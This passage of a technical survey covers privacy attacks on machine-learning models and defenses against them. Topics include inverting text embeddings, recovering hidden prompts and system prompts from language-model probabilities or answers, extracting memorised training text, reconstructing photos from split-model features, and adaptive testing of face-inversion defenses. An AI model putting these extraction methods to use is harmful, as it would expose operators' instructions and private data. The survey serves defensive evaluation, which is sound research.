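$$\|h(y)-y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y) - d\sigma^2$$

The first term keeps the output near the input. The second penalises the network for following every small change in the input, since many of those changes are noise. On average, the whole expression equals the squared distance between $h(y)$ and the clean embedding, even though the clean embedding doesn't appear in it. These are the results on GTR-base with $\sigma = 0.01$, where F1 measures the overlap in individual words:

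| Embeddings and attack | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, Vec2Text | 62.5 | 0.87 |
| Noisy, Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 0.50 |
| Noisy, Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 0.58 |
| Noisy, DAEI | 48.8 | 0.77 |

When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise without retraining DAEI, BLEU was still 39.7. Their attacker also lacks matched pairs of clean and noisy embeddings, which many real attackers could make by running an open model like GTR-base on their own texts and adding noise to the output. Those pairs should make the cleaning network easier to train. Noise of 0.01 therefore looks like a weak defense against an attacker who expects it.

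Another attack, ZSInvert, needs no training for each embedding model. A language model writes candidate texts token by token, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.54 on GTR-base at $\sigma = 0.01$, about the same as at 0.001. Wang and colleagues got only 0.15 from the same attack, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues let the attacker query the model without noise. On unprotected embeddings of company emails, GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of ZSInvert's reconstructions leaked something about the original. Leaking something is a weak criterion, but a garbled email that mentions a promotion or a sale can still do harm.

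**Rounding** the numbers in an embedding doesn't require choosing a noise level. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in eight bits, which allows 256 values. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, search quality stayed at 0.281 while Vec2Text's BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0. On Quora's short questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

The ArguAna drop is suspiciously large. If a vector of length 1 spreads its length fairly evenly over 768 numbers, rounding moves each of them by less than 0.001, and random noise of that size lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by only a tenth in 2023. Rounding may have changed the scale of the vectors in a way the attack couldn't handle, but an attacker could correct for that. Seputis and colleagues used published attack models without retraining them, so their result doesn't show that rounding would protect against an attack trained on rounded embeddings.

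*TextCrafter* (2025) optimises the noise added to an embedding to make the text harder to recover, while keeping the protected embedding within a set distance of the original. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defense that multiplies every embedding by a secret factor. If that factor is a single number, an attacker can cancel it by rescaling each embedding to its usual length.

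A developer can also build protection into the embedding model. Song and Raghunathan tried this in 2020 by training against a simulated attacker, and reported partial protection with a small loss of usefulness. Most companies rent their embedding model and can't retrain it, and switching to a protected one means embedding every stored document again. Ordinary training choices may also affect how much text an attacker can recover. Clean embeddings from GTE-base, another open model, gave Vec2Text a BLEU of 43.9, compared with 62.5 for GTR-base. Wang and colleagues suggest that GTE's training preserves general meaning more than exact wording, but they also note that their attack uses the same kind of network as GTR, which may have given it an advantage against that model.

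### Recovering a hidden prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the whole prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. Given one list of 32,000 probabilities per prompt, it exactly reconstructed 27% of prompts to Llama 2 7B and 23% of prompts to the chat version. Much of the information about the prompt is in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose. For example, replacing an early word with a synonym barely changes the likely next tokens but leaves small differences across the rest of the list.

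Morris and colleagues tested the usual sampling settings as defenses. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The attack worked best at a temperature of 1 and worse at higher or lower temperatures. With top-k and top-p, it worked well only when $k$ or $p$ was large enough to keep almost the whole distribution.

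These tests probably flatter the defenses, because the attacker didn't adapt to them. If a service returns every probability with enough precision, an attacker who knows the temperature can reverse it, just as with a face classifier's scores. Top-k and top-p do remove information, but a long list contains far less than its length suggests. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, start from the way a model computes its probabilities. It multiplies a hidden state $h$ of $D$ numbers by a fixed vector $w_i$ for each token $i$, then applies a softmax. For any two tokens,

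$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

In general, $D$ of these differences determine $h$, which in turn determines the whole list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 probabilities would give the attacker as much information as all 100,277. A service could hide 95% of the list and this attacker would lose no information if the same few thousand tokens stayed visible at every step.

The attack uses the saving to read the probabilities at many steps of the model's answer, because parts of the prompt may not affect the output until later. It recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. It did much worse on system messages, the hidden instructions operators most want to protect, with a BLEU score of about 8 to 11 without extra training, compared with 79 for ordinary prompts. A strict top-k limit stops an attacker from reading the probabilities directly, but the attacker can still work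 them out if the service lets customers bias individual tokens. Nazir and colleagues say removing this option stops their attack.

Morris and colleagues called returning only text, with the temperature at zero, a foolproof defense. Later attacks that read only text make that hard to believe. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) recover prompts from ordinary answers. A small encoder turns one or more answers into vectors that the language model can read as input, and the same model, unchanged, then writes out the prompt. The attacker needs the model's weights, which is realistic when a company runs a service on an open model.

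On eight sets of user prompts, the attack averaged a BLEU of 41.8 and recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly. It recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, using eight answers for each. But a competitor who wants to copy a product doesn't need the exact wording of its instructions, and GPT-4o rated the recovered system prompts 94.2 out of 100 for how well they matched the originals.

In the defense test, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the attack's BLEU score only from 35.4 to 30.1. Random answers to the same prompt still share a subject, and the attack had trained on varied answers. Ye and colleagues also tried adding noise inside the model's first layer. This protected the prompt better, but the setting they considered the best balance cut the BLEU score of the model's normal output by about 8%. An attacker who trained on answers from the noisy model might undo some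 of the protection.

Shorter answers should help where the product allows them. As Ye and colleagues point out, "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2", and no attacker can tell from that answer which one the user typed.

### Text that a language model has memorised

Language models can also leak their training data by repeating passages from it. In this case the private text is stored in the weights, so training-time defenses can help.

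Removing duplicates from the training data takes fewer resources than the other defenses. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates doesn't protect an unusual passage that appears only once.

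Early stopping limits how many times a model sees each passage, which matters most when a company fine-tunes on a small private collection. It isn't enough by itself, because networks can memorise rare strings early in training, before they begin to overfit (Carlini et al., *The Secret Sharer*, 2019).

Private training gives a guarantee but considerably reduces model quality. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, to an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google released it in 2025, it reported no detectable memorisation, and quality similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so a phone number that appears in hundreds of sequences gets much weaker protection, as does a face that appears in many photographs.

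An output filter can block any answer that copies a training passage word for word. Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that such filters let near-copies through, and that a user can get around them by asking for the text in a slightly different style, such as all capitals. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

### When a phone runs the first layers

In a split model, a phone runs the first layers and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. In image networks, shallow features are usually large and detailed, and they preserve the photograph's layout. Deeper features keep less of the picture and more of what the decision needs, but computing them uses more of the phone's battery and memory. Encrypting the connection protects the features from outsiders but not from the server, which has to read them to finish the computation.

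*How Breakable Is Privacy* describes two ways for the server to recover the photograph. If the server has the weights of the phone's layers, it can adjust a trial image until it produces the same features as the photograph. Otherwise, it can train a decoder on pairs of images and features. The decoder is often the greater threat because it doesn't need those weights and can learn to cope with a defense.

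The simplest protection is to add **Laplace noise** to every feature on the device, but a formal privacy guarantee would require far too much noise. If the device sends 8,000 features between 0 and 1, two photographs could differ by up to 8,000 in total. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the noise scale would have to be 800, which is 800 times the range of each feature. Practical defenses add much less noise and rely on tests to show that they work. *How Breakable Is Privacy* puts the usual accuracy loss from noise and from randomly dropped features at about 10%, and warns that a decoder can learn to ignore such disturbances.

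**ResSFL**, published in 2022, trains the device's layers $E$ and the server's layers $C$ against a simulated inverter $D$. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{E,C}\max_{D}\; \mathcal{L}(C(E(x)),y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x, D(E(x)))$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $\mathcal{R}$ is the reconstruction error. The inverter is trained to make $\mathcal{R}$ small, while the device's layers are trained to keep it large without spoiling the classification. ResSFL was designed for systems in which phones also take part in training. It does the computationally heavy training against the inverter in advance, then gives each phone the resulting layers as a starting point. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised the reconstruction error from 0.005 to 0.050 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. How well the protection holds up depends on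 whether a real attacker's decoder is much better than the simulated one.

**Crafter**, from 2024, changes the features of each photograph just before the phone sends them. It searches for features that still work for the server's task but lead an inverter towards a face typical of public photographs rather than the user's own. It is designed for an attacker who retrains on the protected features, which then act as misleading training examples. The phone must run this search for every photograph, which partly defeats the purpose of moving work to the server.

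*How Breakable Is Privacy* also proposes a criterion for which features leak most, based on the mutual information $I(x;z)$ between the photograph $x$ and the features $z$, the remaining uncertainty $H(x\mid z)$ about the photograph, the entropy $H(z)$ of the features, and the average number of nonzero features. The first three overlap heavily. Since $I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x\mid z)$, lowering $I(x;z)$ is the same as raising $H(x\mid z)$ for a given set of photographs, and if the device adds no randomness, $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$. Even so, measuring information makes more sense here than it did for face classifiers, because the server holds the features of the exact photograph to be reconstructed.

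The defense built on this criterion, SiftFunnel, narrows the device's layers so they send fewer features, penalises correlation between features and photographs, and pushes most features to zero. Compared with the best earlier defense, it raised reconstruction error by about 30% and reduced the burden on the device almost twentyfold. Accuracy fell by 3% on average.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe the server poorly. *How Breakable Is Privacy* applies them only to the phone's layers, with a "gray-box" case for a server that has the original design but not the defender's changes. The server may have trained the whole network before splitting it, so it can have every weight without having the photograph. Even a black-box server receives thousands of detailed numbers about each photograph, far more than a customer who sees a classifier's scores. It matters more whether the phone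 adds noise to the features before sending them, and whether the server can collect matching images and features to train a decoder. A server with all the weights may recover less from very noisy features than a server with no weights recovers from clean ones.

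## Testing defenses with attacks adapted to them

An attack accuracy of 10% can mean that a classifier contains little information that helps reconstruct a face, or that the attack's search got stuck. Attack accuracy measures only what the chosen attack recovered, so it is a minimum estimate of the leakage.

Researchers who study adversarial examples ran into this problem first. Defenders repeatedly announced robust classifiers that other researchers then broke by adjusting an existing attack. The attack's original search had failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the settings to suit the defense, then became a normal part of testing in that field. They are not yet standard in model inversion, where papers on defending face classifiers often run PPA with its published settings.

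### A common test bed

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own image sizes, starting weights and evaluators. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a shared toolbox, whose latest version (March 2025) covers 19 attacks and defenses. The toolbox splits each labelled dataset the same way, starts all the defended classifiers from the same pre-trained weights, and runs every attack through the same sequence of steps. It always uses a ResNet-50 as the evaluator for small images and an Inception-v3 for large ones. It also measures how realistic and varied the reconstructions are.

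The toolbox includes five training-time defenses (MID, BiDO, negative label smoothing, TL-DMI and a version of RoLSS) and two output filters (Purifier and SSD). SSD was especially effective against black-box and label-only attacks, but Qiu and colleagues are too broad in concluding that defending at inference works better than defending in training. They left the filters out of the white-box tests because an attacker with the weights can bypass them, and their conclusion depends heavily on SSD, which several of them designed.

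In the white-box tests, a defense's success depended heavily on the classifier it protected. The table compares the same defense settings on a very accurate classifier and a less accurate one. Each cell gives test accuracy, then attack accuracy:

| Defense | Accurate classifier | Less accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% / 97.2% | 92.2% / 68.6% |
| MID | 96.7% / 100% | 88.2% / 56.8% |
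| BiDO | 98.0% / 98.6% | 88.6% / 58.2% |
| TL-DMI | 97.6% / 99.4% | 89.2% / 31.6% |

None of the three defenses protected the accurate classifier. All three lowered attack accuracy on the less accurate one, but they also lowered its test accuracy, which reduces leakage by itself. Qiu and colleagues controlled for this when they tested negative label smoothing, by stopping the undefended classifier's training early. PPA succeeded 82.6% of the time against the undefended classifier, which had 86.1% test accuracy, and 32.0% against the defended one, which had 86.9%. Lower test accuracy can't explain that drop, but PPA's search may have failed to find information that the defended classifier still leaks.

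### Robustness behind a filter

Qiu and colleagues also tried to fool the same kinds of defended classifier with adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD follow the classifier's gradients, in one step and in many steps. OnePixel changes a single pixel and uses the returned scores to choose it by trial and error. These are the shares of attempts that produced a wrong name, so lower is more robust:

| Defense | FGSM | PGD | OnePixel |
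|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| MID | 100% | 99.7% | 69.5% |
| BiDO | 100% | 100% | 82.6% |
| Negative label smoothing | 99.7% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| TL-DMI | 100% | 100% | 87.3% |
| RoLSS variant | 82.6% | 98.5% | 10.0% |
| Purifier | 93.9% | 89.7% | 7.5% |
| SSD | 90.2% | 99.5% | 20.9% |

An attacker with the weights should usually be able to get around a filter, even though both filters seem to make the classifier more robust and four of the five training-time defenses don't. A filter doesn't change the classifier behind it, so the attacker can alter a photograph until it fools the bare classifier, then submit it to the service. If a slightly altered photograph of Alice makes the bare classifier answer "Bob", a filter that keeps the top name will pass "Bob" on to the customer. Purifier and SSD change only a minority of names, so they should stop few of these photographs.

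The likely explanation is that the filters interfered with the attacks. Hidden gradients can't fully explain the result, because OnePixel lost the most effectiveness and doesn't use gradients. It does need informative scores, which both filters distort. PGD still fooled the classifier behind SSD 99.5% of the time, so SSD didn't hide much from an attack that takes many steps. One could test for interference directly by computing the altered photographs on the bare classifier and counting how many still fool it when the filter is added.

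### Changing the loss and the step size

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer tested how much of the reported protection remains after simple changes to PPA, a white-box attack. They compared 13 kinds of target model: nine defenses, Mixup, ordinary adversarial training at two strengths, and no defense. With two datasets and two architectures (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169), that made 52 networks. They attacked each network with default PPA and two altered versions, targeting 100 people in each attack.

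The altered versions keep the same generator and change only two settings. They raise the initial learning rate, which sets the size of the search's steps, from 0.005 to 0.05. They also replace PPA's Poincaré loss, one with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with cross-entropy on negatively smoothed labels ($\alpha = -0.05$). The second version attacks with the defense's own loss, whose gradient doesn't vanish at full confidence, so the search can keep improving a face that the classifier already accepts. Larger steps may also move the search out of regions where it would otherwise get stuck.

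These are the results for ResNet-152. The attack columns give default PPA first, then the most successful of the three versions:

| Network | FaceScrub, test accuracy | FaceScrub, attack accuracy | CelebA, test accuracy | CelebA, attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.3% | 82.3% → 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% → 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% → 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
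| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% → 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% → 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| Weakened skip connections | 86.9% | 34.3% → 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9% → 4.5% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% → 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% → 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% → 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% → 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
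| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% → 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% → 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% → 84.2% | 81.8% | 41.5% → 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% → 63.2% | 74.8% | 26.6% → 36.4% |

Attack accuracy rose in 25 of the 26 cases. On FaceScrub, the biggest rise was against negative label smoothing, which had looked like one of the best defenses. For models trained with it, the average FaceNet distance from the reconstructions to the nearest real photograph fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about what default PPA achieves against an undefended model. FaceNet is separate from the evaluator, so the faces really did get closer to the targets.

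Under the stronger attack, Trap-MID leaks more on FaceScrub than the undefended network does under default PPA. A fairer comparison uses the stronger attack on the undefended network too, which raises attack accuracy there to 96.9%. Against that baseline, negative label smoothing still lowers attack accuracy by 28 percentage points, Trap-MID by 10 and Mixup by 6.

Results on CelebA were more mixed. Adapting the attack hardly changed leakage under negative label smoothing, though that defense had already been much weaker there than on FaceScrub. Leakage under Trap-MID more than tripled but stayed below half the undefended level, and MIDRE also still leaked clearly less than the undefended model. The networks without full skip connections leaked almost nothing, but they misidentified around half of ordinary photographs. MID leaked more than the undefended model.

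Neither altered version is best against every defense. Cross-entropy did best against MID and Mixup on FaceScrub, but against BiDO it lowered attack accuracy from 75.4% to 57.5%. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI on FaceScrub, the only large gain was against negative label smoothing, from 8.7% to 53.2%, and most of the other results got worse. Default IF-GMI reached 76.1% against Mixup and 77.4% against MIDRE, far above default PPA. Testing those two defenses with PPA alone would have badly underestimated the leakage, even if the attack was run correctly.

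Some defense designers had already tried adapting attacks to their defenses. Struppek and colleagues tested negative label smoothing against other losses and other learning rates, but they never combined cross-entropy with a higher learning rate, and the weakness appeared only with that combination. The attack most closely tailored to a defense also isn't necessarily the most effective. The attack that Tran and colleagues adapted to MIDRE's erasing didn't work, whereas the generic changes raised attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 45.6% to 70.4%.

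AT-AT is the exception, since no version of PPA succeeded more than 10.9% of the time across both datasets and both architectures. The network may contain little that an attacker can use, but testing two altered attacks doesn't rule out a third that works. Smith and colleagues present AT-AT as an experimental tool rather than a practical defense because it deliberately sacrifices adversarial robustness.

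### The judge matters too

Someone also has to decide whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Smith and colleagues scored the same saved images with two evaluators, the usual Inception-v3 and another Inception-v3 that had gone through adversarial training, which should make it rely more on visible features. On real FaceScrub photographs the two are right 96.9% and 93.3% of the time. On reconstructions from default PPA they disagree sharply:

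| Target network (FaceScrub, ResNet-152) | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.81 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.85 |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.23 |

The stronger adversarial training roughly halves the leakage or roughly doubles it, depending on which of the two evaluators is used. Measurements with FaceNet suggest that it changes little. The robust evaluator relies on visible features, as people do, but it was trained with the same method as the networks it scores so highly, and the scores may be high simply because both rely on similar features. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth.

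The standard evaluator can also accept far too many reconstructions. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found many that it accepts although they don't look like the target. They compare these to Type I adversarial examples, which are images changed so much that a person would no longer recognize the original class, although the network still assigns it. Such images tend to fool other networks trained for the same task, and the evaluator is one of those networks.

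Ho and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, and used Gemini to judge whether two faces belong to the same person. It correctly classified 93.8% of matching pairs and 95.6% of non-matching ones. All 27 attack set-ups succeeded at most 80% of the time by this measure, even those with standard scores above 90%. Gemini also makes errors, so an attack that recovers nothing could still score about 4% if Gemini wrongly accepts that share of strangers.

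Human judgments also differ from attack accuracy. Qiu and colleagues showed 160 people five real photographs of each target and asked them to pick the three most similar reconstructions from a range of attacks. Participants picked images from the white-box version of Mirror 49% of the time and images from PLG-MI 33% of the time. The standard evaluator had ranked the two in the opposite order, with attack accuracies of 34.8% for Mirror and 92.6% for PLG-MI. Mirror's images are more realistic, which may have influenced participants, but that realism would also influence a stranger trying to recognise a victim.

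### Robustness as a warning sign

Torp and colleagues found a link between adversarial robustness and leakage, but it covered only undefended networks and three defenses. They expected defenses that disrupt the attacker's gradients to be exceptions. Their expectation looked right at first. When Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to 32 networks trained in other ways, its pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.952 to 0.317.

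The exceptions might be genuine, or the default attack might have failed on them. To find out, Smith and colleagues fitted a new regression to 16 networks (undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI) and used it to predict the other 32. The formula is

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 R_{0.0025} + \beta_3 R_{0.0005} + \beta_4 R_{0.00001}$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted attack accuracy, $A$ is test accuracy and each $R$ is robust accuracy under input changes up to the limit shown. They repeated the exercise with different measurements of leakage:

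| Attack | Evaluator | Fit on the 32 other networks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default PPA | Standard | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Strongest of the three | Standard | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Default PPA | Robust | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Strongest of the three | Robust | 0.740 | 16 points |

The formula's predictions improve as the attacks do, which supports the idea that some apparent exceptions were failed attacks. But most of the improvement in fit comes from changing the evaluator, which risks making the argument circular. A robust evaluator gives much higher scores to images from robust networks, and the formula uses robustness to predict those scores. The 32 networks also come from only eight kinds of training, which limits their variety.

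The relationship between fragility and privacy doesn't always hold, as Trap-MID shows. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Trap-MID and TL-DMI both lose all their accuracy under changes of 0.0005 and keep about 85% of it under changes of 0.00001. Yet the strongest attack succeeds 87.3% of the time against Trap-MID and 45.9% against TL-DMI. A network can be fragile because it has learned triggers and still encode what the people in its training data look like.

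Smith and colleagues suggest why robustness and leakage might go together. The attack can only make changes to a face that its generator can produce. A robust network's gradients tend to point towards visible changes the generator can make, such as a different nose or jaw. Much of a fragile network's gradient points towards faint patterns that no realistic face would contain. To test this explanation, they measured how much of each gradient lay in directions the generator could produce. As expected, that share was 0.42 for the weaker adversarial training on FaceScrub, 0.14 for the undefended network and 0.02 for AT-AT. But it was 0.22 for negative label smoothing and 0.01 for Trap-MID, both of which the altered attacks largely defeated. Across the 32 held-out networks, the share predicted leakage very poorly, with a fit of 0.085.

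Testers can use a correlation of this kind to decide where to look harder. If a network seems private but is also accurate and robust, the attack is the first thing to suspect. The formula's typical error of 16 percentage points is too large to certify any single network, and the correlation can't show that robustness causes leakage. Torp and colleagues provide better evidence of a cause with an experiment that randomly assigned networks to AT-AT, but it covers only one training method under default PPA.

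### The disagreement over Mixup

In November 2026, a month after those results, Zhang and colleagues reported their favourable result for Mixup, an attack accuracy of 10.9% on FaceScrub. Smith and colleagues had measured 48.8%. Both groups used default PPA, so the altered attacks can't explain the gap, but different Mixup settings might.

Zhang and colleagues set Mixup's $\alpha$ to 2.5, and Smith and colleagues set it to 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.4$, about 48% of the blended photographs are at least 90% one person, so the network still trains on many nearly normal faces. With $\alpha = 2.5$, only about 3% are, and this heavier blending could plausibly protect much better. But Zhang and colleagues ran only default attacks and measured attack accuracy with one standard evaluator, the kind of test that had made negative label smoothing look stronger than it was.

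The regression can be checked against the Mixup network with $\alpha = 2.5$, which had 94.6% test accuracy and robust accuracies of zero, 75.6% and 92.3% at the three limits. For those values, the formula for the standard evaluator predicts an attack accuracy of about 58% under default PPA and about 83% under the strongest version. Zhang and colleagues measured only 10.9% with the default attack. Either heavy Mixup breaks the usual link between robustness and leakage, or the default attack failed on this network. Running the altered attacks on it would do much to settle which explanation is right, but until someone does, neither paper refutes the other.

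### Checking a claim about a defense

A reader who meets a new defense with an impressively low attack accuracy can check these points:

1. Did the testers tune the attack for this defense, and did they vary the loss and the step size together? They should have given the undefended network the same stronger attack.
2. Did they try attacks that work in different ways? For a model behind a web service, at least one should need only the predicted label.
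3. Was the undefended network equally accurate? If the defense costs five points of test accuracy, an undefended network whose training stopped early is the right comparison.
4. How confident was the target model in the failed reconstructions? If its confidence in the target person was still low at the end, the search never reached its own goal, and its failure says little about privacy.
5. Who judged the images? Agreement between two differently trained evaluators, a separate face-recognition network and a few human judges is worth more than a very low score from one evaluator.
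6. Is the network also robust to adversarial examples? A network that is accurate, robust and private would be a real advance, so it deserves an especially determined attack.
7. Does the protection hold on other datasets, architectures and training runs?
8. Is the secret a person's general appearance or one particular photograph? The usual measures cover the former. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* proposes a separate score for the recovery of single training images, because a defense can hide what Alice usually looks like without protecting the one photograph she most wants to keep private.
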